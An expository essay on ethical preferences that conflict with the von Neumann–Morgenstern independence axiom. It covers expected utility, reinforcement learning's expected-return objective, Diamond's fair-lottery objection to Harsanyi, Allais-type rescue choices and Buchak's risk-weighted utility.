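# Ethical preferences that violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom

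## Lotteries, the independence axiom and cumulative reward

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Under it, an option's value is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in the 1940s by showing that anyone whose preferences meet four axioms chooses as if maximizing this sum. One of the axioms, independence, conflicts with some widely held ethical judgements, such as the judgement that people with equal claims to a good should get equal chances of it. Independence also underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act to collect as much reward as possible. The conflict therefore matters to moral theory and to anyone who wants to train a program to act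 on such judgements.

### Lotteries and mixtures

In this theory, a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Many writers call it a "prospect". For example, an operation with a 95 percent chance of recovery and a 5 percent chance of complications is a lottery. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on that outcome, so a person can rank certain recovery and likely recovery on one scale.

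Given lotteries A and B and a probability p, the mixture pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that gives each outcome p times its probability under A plus (1 − p) times its probability under B. This is equivalent to flipping a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, then playing A on heads and B on tails. For example, if A gives an apple for certain and B gives an apple or a banana with equal probability, the half-half mixture gives an apple with probability 3/4 and a banana with probability 1/4.

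A two-stage gamble and a one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities count as the same lottery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats this as a background technical assumption, while the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists it as a fifth axiom, Reduction. Someone who cares about how the chances are produced, and not just how large they are, may already disagree with the theory on this point.

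Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato follow other economists in calling such cases "risk", as in roulette, and cases where no probabilities are given "uncertainty", as in a horse race. Leonard Savage developed a theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954, in which the outcome of an act depends on which state of the world is actual. His counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, under which a comparison of two acts should ignore the states in which both lead to the same outcome.

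### The four axioms

The axioms are conditions on how the relation "at least as good as" ranks lotteries. Two lotteries are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. The mathematics is the same whether the ranking expresses one person's tastes or a moral judgement about what is better overall.

Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, either one is better or they are equally good. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this, but someone who has no view about how they compare does not. Such gaps are easy to find in ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of comparing two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

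Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and end up three pence poorer with what she started with. (If she sees the whole scheme coming she will stop early, but *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* includes a modified sequence that costs even a far-sighted person a penny.)

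Continuity is the condition that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, if a holiday in Cardiff is better than one in Bangkok, and Bangkok is better than Amsterdam, then some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam must be exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. Many people balk at this when A is a gain of $10 and C is death, yet the same people will accept a small risk of death by crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill they dropped.

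Under the independence axiom, a lottery A is at least as good as a lottery B exactly when, for any lottery C and any probability p above zero, pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the axiom with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. Both yield chocolate on tails, but on heads one yields an apple and the other a banana. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers an apple to a banana must prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the chance of heads, as long as it is above zero.

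The argument for independence is that tails gives you no reason to prefer one coin over the other, because you get chocolate either way. On heads you get the fruit, and you prefer the apple, so you should pick the coin that offers it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) compares the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, which lets one strike the same term from both sides. But the argument assumes that the worth of the apple on heads doesn't depend on what tails would have brought. That seems harmless for fruit, but much less obviously so when heads and tails decide which of two people gets something they both need.

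### Why independence makes value linear

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem runs as follows. A ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

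EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, because au + b represents the same ranking whenever a is positive.

Suppose someone finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. By independence, a lottery with an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam stays equally good when Bangkok is replaced with the gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam. This gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, so the lottery's utility is 3/8, the average of Bangkok's 3/4 and Amsterdam's 0. The utility of any lottery can be found the same way, by replacing each outcome with an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes and adding up the chances of the best.

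So value is linear in probabilities:

EU(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·EU(A) + (1 − p)·EU(B).

This means that moving one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff always adds the same amount of value, whether the chance of Cardiff goes from 0 to 1 percent, from 40 to 41, or from 99 to 100.

Independence is the axiom responsible for this, as one can see by dropping the others. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a result that Melvin Hausner published in 1954: without continuity, lotteries still have expected utilities, except that each utility is now a ranked list of numbers. The first entry decides the comparison, and the second matters only when the first entries tie. A designer might put the probability of avoiding a catastrophe first and everything else second. Every entry in the list is still a weighted average. Drop independence instead, and the averaging goes. The forum essay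 *On The Independence Axiom* makes the point that a person can still rank lotteries consistently, and even give each lottery a number, without being bound to expected utility. (The numbers require a suitably strong form of continuity.)

Ordinary caution about money does not violate independence. Someone might prefer a sure £100 to a 20 percent chance of £1000, although the gamble pays £200 on average. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns this person a utility of 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1000. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.8, less than the 1 she gets from the sure £100. Her preference satisfies independence because expected utility is linear in probability, even when utility is not linear in money.

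The theorem also does not show that u measures how well off somebody is. Mongin and Pivato explain that if expected utility is positive, its cube ranks every lottery in the same order, so the axioms do not single out the original numbers as amounts of welfare or strengths of preference. A moral theorist who interprets the numbers that way has added an assumption.

### Betweenness

A weaker principle follows from independence and is often easier to test against moral intuition. Suppose A and B are equally good. Put B in the place of C and let p be 1/2:

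½A + ½B is exactly as good as ½B + ½B.

But ½B + ½B is simply B, so the half-half mixture is exactly as good as B, and hence as good as A.

This property is called betweenness, and the same derivation works for any other p. If A is strictly better than B, a similar argument shows that any mixture giving both a positive probability is strictly worse than A and strictly better than B, which explains the name. So a mixture can't be better than both of the lotteries it combines.

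With three outcomes, every lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with curves joining lotteries that are equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), betweenness makes these curves straight, and full independence also makes them parallel. Some rivals of expected utility theory keep the lines straight but let them fan out. A preference that breaks betweenness therefore departs further from the orthodox theory than one that breaks only independence. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond defended a preference that breaks betweenness. He objected to John Harsanyi's utilitarianism on the grounds that a fair lottery between two people can be better than giving the good to either.

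### Reinforcement learning as a case of expected utility

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the environment is in some state and the agent takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, perhaps partly at random, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The sequence of states and actions that occurs is called a history, or trajectory.

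The return of a history is the sum of the rewards along it. Often the designer discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. Rewards of 2, −1, 0 and 4 give a return of 5 without discounting, and about 4.02 with a discount factor of 0.9. An individual reward, such as 7, has no meaning on its own. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that rewards get their meaning from the preferences over behaviour that they represent.

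Because chance is involved, a policy can usually lead to more than one history. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of each possible history, and so define a lottery over histories. The agent aims to maximize expected return, which is the sum over histories of each history's probability times its return. A policy that gives a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability has an expected return of 5, so it ranks above a policy with a guaranteed return of 4. Expected return is von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility formula, with histories as outcomes and returns as utilities. An agent that ranks policies by expected return therefore satisfies all four axioms, including independence.

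Betweenness also carries over. If an agent has two policies, each with an expected return of 5, and flips a coin at the start to decide which to follow, its expected return is still 5. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) states more generally that, in environments whose state the agent can fully observe, the value of a randomized policy is an interpolation between the values of deterministic policies. Some popular training methods add a bonus for randomness in the agent's behaviour, which violates independence wherever the agent makes a choice. Pitis reconciles the bonus with the axiom by keeping independence for chance events in the environment and exempting the agent's own choices.

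Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues investigated exactly which assumptions this requires. For finite histories, the four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, needs a further axiom about time. To construct the history-dependent reward, let the reward for each step be the change it makes to the utility of the history up to that point. When these changes are added, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus a constant. A goal that no function from histories to numbers can express therefore violates at least one of the axioms. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives several examples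 of such goals, and leaves open whether the goals or the axioms are at fault.

### Before and after the draw

A hundred colleagues each hold one ticket in a raffle for a bicycle. Before the draw, each has a 1 percent chance of winning. Afterwards, one has the bicycle and the other ninety-nine have nothing. Economists would say the colleagues are equal ex ante (before the uncertainty is resolved) but very unequal ex post (after it is resolved).

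Expected utility theory assigns value to outcomes and uses probabilities only as weights. Expected return works the same way, since the return belongs to a completed history. Suppose the winner takes home the same bicycle after a fair draw as after a rigged one. If the description of the outcome mentions only who has the bicycle, the fairness of the draw cannot add to the value of the result. People do not always judge results this way. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) questions whether preferences over trajectories should satisfy independence without extra assumptions, because people often consider what could have happened when they judge what did.

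Concern for fair chances is one source of such judgements, and a special concern for certainty, such as being certain that nobody will die, may be another. Which of these moral preferences actually violate linearity, and can an agent that maximizes expected cumulative reward have them?

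## Diamond's objection to Harsanyi: why a fair lottery can be better than either outcome

The dispute over fair chances grew out of an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best option is the one that gives people the greatest total well-being. Utilitarians need a reason to add up people's well-being rather than combine it in some other way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took the adding for granted. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi set out to derive it from expected utility theory and a principle about unanimous preferences.

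### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries over complete states of society satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person i has an expected utility function Uᵢ. He assumes the same of a "social observer", who judges which lottery is better overall. The observer also follows the Pareto principle, so she is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, and she prefers one to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other. This is the ex ante form of the principle because it concerns people's preferences before the lotteries are played.

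From these premises it follows that the observer's utility for any lottery p is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where every weight is positive. Mongin and Pivato point out that the indifference half of the Pareto principle is enough for the formula, but then some weights could be zero or negative. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes Harsanyi's own description of his philosophical assumptions as "almost trivial".

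A small case shows why the theorem holds. Anna and Ben both need a kidney. Each has utility 1 with a kidney and 0 without, and (1, 0) stands for the outcome in which Anna gets one and Ben does not. Compare two coin tosses:

- On heads both get a kidney, and on tails neither does.
- On heads Anna gets a kidney, and on tails Ben does.

Anna has a half chance of a kidney either way, and so does Ben. Both are therefore indifferent between the tosses, and by the Pareto principle so is the observer. By independence, the observer's utility for a toss is the average of her utilities for its two outcomes. So

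½W(1, 1) + ½W(0, 0) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1).

If we set W(0, 0) = 0, then W(1, 1) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1), so the value of helping both people is exactly the sum of the values of helping each alone.

The general argument works the same way. By Pareto indifference, the observer's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities. Each individual's utility for a mixture of two lotteries is an average of their utilities for the two. If the observer's utility averages in the same way, it must be a linear function of the individual utilities, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

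The argument uses social independence in that last step, where W averages. Without it, the observer's utility would still depend only on individual utilities, but it would not have to be their sum. Mongin separates the observer's continuity axiom from her independence axiom and finds that only independence is crucial to the utilitarian result.

Someone who cares about equality of results could prefer the first toss, because it leaves Anna and Ben equal however the coin lands, while the second is certain to leave them unequal. She would then have to reject the ex ante Pareto principle. Diamond, however, objected to independence rather than to this principle.

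There are other gaps between the theorem and utilitarianism. The weights need not be equal, so an observer can count Anna's utility twice as heavily as Ben's and still satisfy every premise. Harsanyi later rescaled people's utilities to make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the utilities in the formula may not measure well-being. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. When people disagree about the probabilities as well as about what they want, no observer can satisfy both expected utility theory and the Pareto principle, except in some special cases. Mongin and Pivato attribute this conflict to "spurious unanimity", in which people favour the same gamble for incompatible reasons, for example because each expects to be the winner.

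Diamond's objection does not depend on any of these gaps. It stands even if the weights are equal, the utilities measure well-being, and everyone agrees that the coin is fair.

### One kidney and two patients

Diamond (1967) replied to Harsanyi in a two-page comment, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. The economist Robert Strotz had used much the same example several years earlier as a paradox about just distributions of income, but Diamond used it to challenge Harsanyi's theorem.

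Suppose there is now only one kidney. Anna and Ben need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. The hospital can give it to Anna, or it can toss a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Anna | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Toss the coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". Many people agree, but an observer who treats the two patients alike and accepts independence can't.

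1. Anna and Ben have equal claims, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good.
2. Mix each of these with (1, 0), half and half. By independence the two mixtures are equally good, so ½(0, 1) + ½(1, 0) is exactly as good as ½(1, 0) + ½(1, 0).
3. The first mixture is the coin toss. The second gives Anna the kidney whatever happens.
4. So tossing the coin is exactly as good as giving the kidney to Anna.

Harsanyi's formula with equal weights gives the same answer. The total utility is 1 whether Anna or Ben gets the kidney, so the toss has an expected total of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving Anna the kidney. This holds for any odds, so a lottery that gives Anna a 99 percent chance and Ben a 1 percent chance is exactly as good as the fair one.

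Diamond's preference therefore violates betweenness as well as independence. He ranked the mixture of two equally good outcomes above both of them.

State dominance, the obvious weaker replacement for independence, also implies that the two options in the table are equally good. This is the condition that an option is at least as good overall if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists regard it as compelling, and that many alternatives to expected utility theory include it. On heads, the two options have the same outcome. On tails, one gives the kidney to Anna and the other gives it to Ben, which is equally good. Each option is therefore at least as good as the other in every state, so they are equally good overall.

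The conflict is sharper if Anna would live one day longer with the kidney than Ben would, and this makes it very slightly better for her to get it. Someone who favoured the toss when the claims were exactly equal would presumably not give it up over one day. But the toss is now just as good as giving Anna the kidney if the coin lands heads, since she gets it either way, and slightly worse if it lands tails and Ben gets it.

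That is a real problem for Diamond's view, and probably the hardest one for his supporters to answer. They can say that dominance is false when fairness is at stake. Or they can follow the philosopher John Broome and count unfairness as part of the outcome, so Anna getting the kidney after a toss and Anna getting it without one are different outcomes.

### What the example refutes

Harsanyi's conclusion follows from his premises, so Diamond's example is not a mathematical counterexample to the theorem. (Harsanyi's original proof was incomplete, but others have supplied rigorous ones.) If Diamond is right that the toss is better, and the table describes the outcomes correctly, then one of the premises is false as a moral principle. Diamond concluded that the false premise was the one requiring the social observer to obey expected utility theory.

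Diamond's objection is compatible with Harsanyi's other premises. Anna and Ben can both be expected utility maximizers who value a half chance of the kidney half as much as the kidney itself. The Pareto principle doesn't settle the choice, since Anna prefers the gift and Ben prefers the toss.

An observer who gives up the weighted sum can also prefer the coin toss while caring only about how good Anna's and Ben's prospects are. She could, for example, add 1 to each person's expected utility and multiply the two results. The coin toss then scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and the gift to Anna scores 2 × 1 = 2, so the toss ranks first. This method respects the Pareto principle, because the product rises whenever either person's expected utility rises. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal 1992) derives a quadratic formula of this general kind.

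Many egalitarians side with Harsanyi on this question, so the dispute does not simply divide utilitarians from egalitarians. If what matters is how unequal people end up, tossing a coin for the kidney and giving it directly to one patient are equally good, because either way one patient has a kidney and the other has none. Mongin and Pivato say that the example is now usually interpreted as a clash between two kinds of egalitarianism, one about people's prospects and one about their results.

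They also report a case from Adler and Sanchirico (2006) in which ex ante and ex post egalitarians prefer different policies. One policy gives Anna a utility of 3 and Ben a utility of 1 for certain. The other uses a coin toss to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The total is always 4, so a utilitarian is indifferent. An ex ante egalitarian prefers the coin toss because it gives each person an expected utility of 2. An ex post egalitarian prefers the certain policy because it leaves a gap of 2 between Anna and Ben, while the coin toss leaves a gap of 4. Adler and Sanchirico side with the ex post view. Concern for equality therefore doesn't require lotteries, but Diamond's example does show that people who think fair chances matter in themselves can't accept independence for social choices without changing how they describe the outcomes.

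### Why a chance might matter

After the toss, one patient has a kidney and the other is still ill. If Ben loses, the chance he had does nothing for his health, so a defender of the lottery has to explain why having it mattered.

In 1841 a ship sank, and a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. At his trial, Judge Baldwin held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. In a passage that Epstein and Segal quote, he called a lottery "the fairest mode", said that only such a method puts people with equal rights "upon an equal footing", and added that it guards against "partiality and oppression".

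Baldwin's last point is a good reason to use lotteries, but it poses no difficulty for expected utility theory. If officials who are free to choose will favour their friends, then over time letting them choose leads to more corruption, more resentment and less trust in hospitals, and a utilitarian can count all of these bad results. Epstein and Segal mention another reason: a lottery spares people from "playing God" when lives are at stake. This may also be partly about results, if having to choose who dies is terrible for the doctor.

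To isolate Diamond's point, suppose that the doctor is honest, that nobody will ever find out how she decided, and that she gives the kidney to Anna because Anna's name comes first in the alphabet. If Ben has a complaint, it seems to be that his claim was as strong as Anna's and the doctor did nothing about it. She couldn't divide the kidney, but she could have divided the chance of getting it equally by tossing a coin. The complaint can also be put in terms of respect, since going by the alphabet treats Ben's claim as though it counted for nothing, when a toss would have let it count for as much as Anna's until the coin landed.

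The same reasoning applies to burdens. If the army needs one of two equally suitable people, most people would think it fairer to draw lots than to send one of them without a draw. But Epstein and Segal observe that a draft lottery makes it harder for people to plan their lives, because they usually have to do so before they learn the result. A utilitarian could reasonably oppose a lottery for that reason, but Diamond claims only that fairness counts in its favour.

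The case for a lottery depends on Anna and Ben having equal claims. If Anna will die without the kidney and Ben will only be mildly inconvenienced, hardly anyone would want to toss a coin. (1, 0) is then much better than (0, 1), and giving Ben a chance does too little good to justify risking the worse outcome.

### Sen's support

Sen did much to make the example well known. Epstein and Segal name him and Diamond as leading critics of social independence. They report that both thought the axiom unacceptably implied that only the final result matters, and not the process of choosing.

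Sen's early discussion was more guarded than this suggests. Mongin and Pivato note that in 1970 he pointed out that Diamond's argument assumes we can compare people's levels of well-being. Adding utilities only requires comparing gains, such as whether Anna would gain as much from the kidney as Ben would. Saying that the gift leaves Anna well off and Ben badly off requires comparing their levels too. If Ben has led a long and happy life and Anna has been ill since childhood, the kidney might still benefit them equally, so the totals would be the same as before, but it is no longer obvious that fairness calls for an even chance.

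This limits the argument but does little to defend independence, since Diamond can stipulate that the two patients start out equally well off. Sen dropped the point in his later exchanges with Harsanyi.

### Does social choice have its own standard of rationality?

In the title of a 1975 article answering his critics, Harsanyi asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", where "Bayesian" means following expected utility theory. He thought they did not. On Mongin and Pivato's account, he argued that a social observer should obey ordinary standards of rationality, and that these include the expected utility axioms. Three years later, in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, Harsanyi (1978) still defended the axioms as "absolutely inescapable" criteria for policy decisions.

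Sen replied that this begs the question. Diamond's critics and supporters agree that the observer should be rational, but disagree about whether rationality includes independence, which is what the example of the two patients tests. If someone thinks carefully about the case and still prefers the toss, repeating that her preference is irrational doesn't refute her.

Sen seems right about this. There is also a reason why independence could hold for individuals but fail for societies. When one person tosses a coin for fruit, it is easy to ignore what tails would have brought. But when a hospital tosses a coin to decide whether Anna or Ben gets a kidney, Ben gets it if the coin lands tails. Even if it lands heads, the fact that he had a real chance can still matter to how the hospital treated him.

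Harsanyi could answer that state dominance is harder to give up than independence. Sen's reply also works against an appeal to dominance, but less well, because choosing something that can't turn out better still seems like a mistake to many people after they have thought about it.

### The lottery of birth

Harsanyi's more interesting argument was that chance had already determined Anna's and Ben's genes, parents and illnesses before the hospital faced its decision. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

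One version of Harsanyi's argument relies on his earlier work on impartiality. Imagine an observer who must choose the hospital's policy without knowing which of the two patients she will be, and who thinks each equally likely. If the hospital gives the kidney to Anna, the observer has a half chance of getting it, because she has a half chance of being Anna. If the hospital tosses a coin, her chance is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½, which is also a half. Harsanyi concluded that the toss seems fairer only to someone who has forgotten that the observer already has an equal chance of being either patient.

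Mongin and Pivato cite a reply by Grant and colleagues (2010), who distinguish lotteries over identities from lotteries over outcomes and deny that an observer has to treat them alike. Under the first policy, the observer is uncertain only about who she is. Under the second, she has a chance of the kidney whoever she is, and she may well prefer this kind of uncertainty. The distinction is plausible because the lottery over identities is imaginary. There was no actual event in which Ben could have become Anna, so it would be strange to tell him that he has already had his chance because he might have been somebody else.

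The argument is harder to dismiss when the natural lottery is a real one. The Big Questions' *What's Fair is Fair* (2015) gives an informal version about school places. Whatever method the authorities use, 500 children will end up in bad schools through no fault of their own. Most people think it fair to decide by tossing coins and unfair to decide by skin colour, yet a child has no more control over a coin than over the colour of her skin. The post then adds an intermediate case in which each family tosses a coin before the children are born, perhaps several generations before, and the result determines which school they attend. Is that worse than letting the children toss coins at the age of four?

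Part of the answer is that whoever adopts a rule based on skin colour knows whom it will favour, which is Judge Baldwin's worry about partiality. Skin colour also goes along with many other advantages and disadvantages, so the same children would keep losing. Neither point applies to the coin tossed before birth. That coin may well be as fair as the later one, and if it is, it makes no difference in itself when the lottery happens or who conducts it.

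Epstein and Segal accept this conclusion but deny that it helps Harsanyi. One of their axioms is that a 50-50 lottery between two equally good options is better than either option if people disagree about which they prefer. The lottery can be natural or artificial. But once it has taken place, the people involved may no longer have equal claims. The axiom then doesn't imply that a second lottery would be better, and a second lottery can even make things worse. If Anna wins the toss, the hospital should give her the kidney rather than toss again.

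Epstein and Segal apply this to several cases offered as objections to Diamond. In one, adapted from Harsanyi, a government could use genetic engineering to reshuffle everyone's genes at random. Harsanyi thought this would be no better than accepting the genes people were born with, and that anyone who values lotteries would have to call it better. Epstein and Segal reply that, viewed from before birth, people's genes were already assigned by lottery, so a second lottery is pointless.

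Sen had used the same case against Harsanyi in 1977. If the reshuffling leaves total utility unchanged, a utilitarian must be indifferent to it. But most people think it would be wrong to take someone's talents or good health and give them to a stranger by lot. Epstein and Segal add a version with organs. Suppose transplants are free and carry no risk. When someone's kidneys fail, society could leave the kidneys where they are, or it could force a randomly chosen person to swap. Total utility is the same either way, so Harsanyi's formula ranks the two policies equally. In Epstein and Segal's theory, the healthy person now has the stronger claim to her own organs, and the forced swap is worse.

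A utilitarian would object that forced transplants cause terror and surgical complications, which lower total utility. That is true of any actual policy, but the example excludes such effects by stipulation, and Harsanyi relied on the same kind of stipulation when he used the gene case against Diamond. At the least, he can't claim these cases as evidence for his view.

In Epstein and Segal's draft case, one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. A critic might say that no lottery is needed, because nature assigned eye colours at random and society can adopt the rule that the green-eyed person goes. Epstein and Segal answer that if society really adopts and keeps to this rule, it is no longer indifferent about whom to send, and their axiom about lotteries does not call for a further draw. If society is still indifferent, a draw is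 better. Whether it is indifferent remains in dispute, and they say their theory cannot determine the answer.

Harsanyi was right that there is nothing special about an official tossing a coin, but his conclusion doesn't follow from this. A natural lottery can be exactly as fair as an artificial one while both are better than no lottery, and that is enough to violate independence. To defend the axiom, he needed to show that a fair lottery of any kind adds nothing, and his comparison with nature doesn't show this.

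The comparison leaves Diamond's supporters with the difficult question of when to start counting chances. Epstein and Segal leave open both the starting point and the weight each person's interests have at that point. Their rule for updating those weights gives less to a person whose prospects were better in the branch that did not occur. This seems reasonable within a single hospital decision, because it stops Ben from demanding another toss. But if the rule applied from before birth, a child born with a serious illness would have a weaker claim to help because she might have been born healthy. Hardly anyone who cares about fair chances would accept that. Diamond's supporters can avoid this result by starting the count later or by denying that birth is a lottery in the relevant sense, but either way they need an account of equal claims from outside the theory of lotteries.

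## Allais-type attitudes to risk in moral choice

Diamond's example needs at least two people. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged independence with choices about money that involve only one person, so fairness plays no part in them. They raise the question of whether it is reasonable to give up something for certainty, which also comes up when other people's lives are at stake.

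### Two rescue choices

Suppose a flood has stranded 500 people and a coordinator must choose a rescue plan. Plan A saves 100 people for certain. Plan B has an 89 percent chance of saving 100, a 10 percent chance of saving all 500 and a 1 percent chance of saving nobody. A coordinator might well choose A, because everyone could die under B, while A is sure to save 100 people. Allais's original example used prizes of 100 million and 500 million francs instead of lives.

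Now suppose the weather is much worse. Plan C has an 11 percent chance of saving 100 people and otherwise saves nobody. Plan D has a 10 percent chance of saving all 500 and otherwise saves nobody. This time D looks better, since the chances are nearly the same and D could save five times as many.

Choosing A and D violates independence. To see why, imagine that one of a hundred numbered tickets determines how each plan turns out.

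| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 100 saved | 100 saved | 100 saved |
| Plan B | 0 saved | 500 saved | 100 saved |
| Plan C | 100 saved | 100 saved | 0 saved |
| Plan D | 0 saved | 500 saved | 0 saved |

A and B have the same result on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence therefore implies that A is better than B exactly when C is better than D.

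The same thing follows from the expected utility formula. If A is better than B, then

u(100) > 0.89u(100) + 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides and adding 0.89u(0) gives

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0),

which means that C is better than D. So no assignment of utilities fits both choices. It doesn't help to say that saving nobody would be a catastrophe, because a very low u(0) counts in favour of C as well as A.

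Savage, who made the sure-thing principle an axiom, chose the equivalents of A and D when he first saw Allais's example. He changed his mind after laying out the options as numbered tickets. Other people keep their choices after seeing the same table. They can say that if the coordinator picks B and draws ticket 1, she has lost 100 people who were certain to live under A, whereas nobody was certain to live under C. That reason depends on the outcomes on the other tickets, and independence rules out such reasons.

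### The rank-dependent formula

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, can accommodate both choices. List a lottery's outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. The lottery's value is

V = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts with the worst outcome's utility, the minimum the lottery guarantees. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least as well as the better outcome. The function r increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

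Let r(p) = p², and give utilities of 0, 1 and 2 to saving nobody, 100 people and 500 people:

- Plan A: 1
- Plan B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- Plan C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- Plan D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

A ranks above B, and D ranks above C, as in the usual choices. With the same utilities, expected utility theory ranks B above A (1.09 against 1) and D above C (0.2 against 0.11).

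The difference comes from ticket 1. Saving no one on that ticket lowers an option's value by 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199 when the chance of saving anyone falls from 100 percent to 99, but by only 0.0121 − 0.01 = 0.0021 when it falls from 11 percent to 10. Saving 500 people instead of 100 on tickets 2 to 11 adds 0.01 in both cases, which is more than enough to make up for the drop from 11 percent to 10 but too little to make up for the loss of certainty.

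These utilities make saving 500 people only twice as good as saving 100. That may be reasonable for millions of francs, but many people would say that saving five times as many lives is five times as good. With utilities of 0, 1 and 5, Plan B scores 0.9801 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.0201 and beats Plan A. A coordinator who counts every life equally and still prefers A needs a more cautious weighting, such as r(p) = p³. B then scores about 0.974, which is below A's score of 1, and D still beats C. But under this weighting, an even chance of saving a group of people or saving nobody is worth only an eighth as much as saving the group for certain. Few people would accept that after thinking about it, so the Allais choices are harder to justify for lives than for money.

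### Buchak's defence

Economists mostly used formulas like this to describe behaviour. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that people who follow one can be rational. She calls her version risk-weighted expected utility.

On the orthodox view, a rational preference depends on how much someone values each outcome and how likely they think it is. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, adds a third attitude, the weight they give to worse outcomes relative to better ones. Two coordinators could agree on the value of every life and every probability and still disagree about whether to secure a good minimum or try for the best result. Buchak thinks both can be rational. She represents this third attitude with a function r of probability, and calls someone risk-avoidant if r is convex, meaning that each extra percentage point of probability counts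 for at least as much as the one before.

Buchak's theory has an advantage in moral cases. Expected utility theory can explain caution about money by supposing that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. To explain a preference for Plan A in the same way, it would have to suppose that the five-hundredth person's life matters less than the first person's. A cautious coordinator may prefer Plan A without believing this, simply because she wants a guarantee. Buchak's theory represents that desire directly.

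*Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) extends the theory to choices made for other people. Someone choosing for herself can use her own attitude to risk, but she has no obvious right to impose it on others. Buchak argues that someone choosing for others should follow their attitudes if she knows them, and otherwise use the most risk-averse reasonable attitude. Buchak then applies this rule to the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment of choosing a society without knowing one's place in it.

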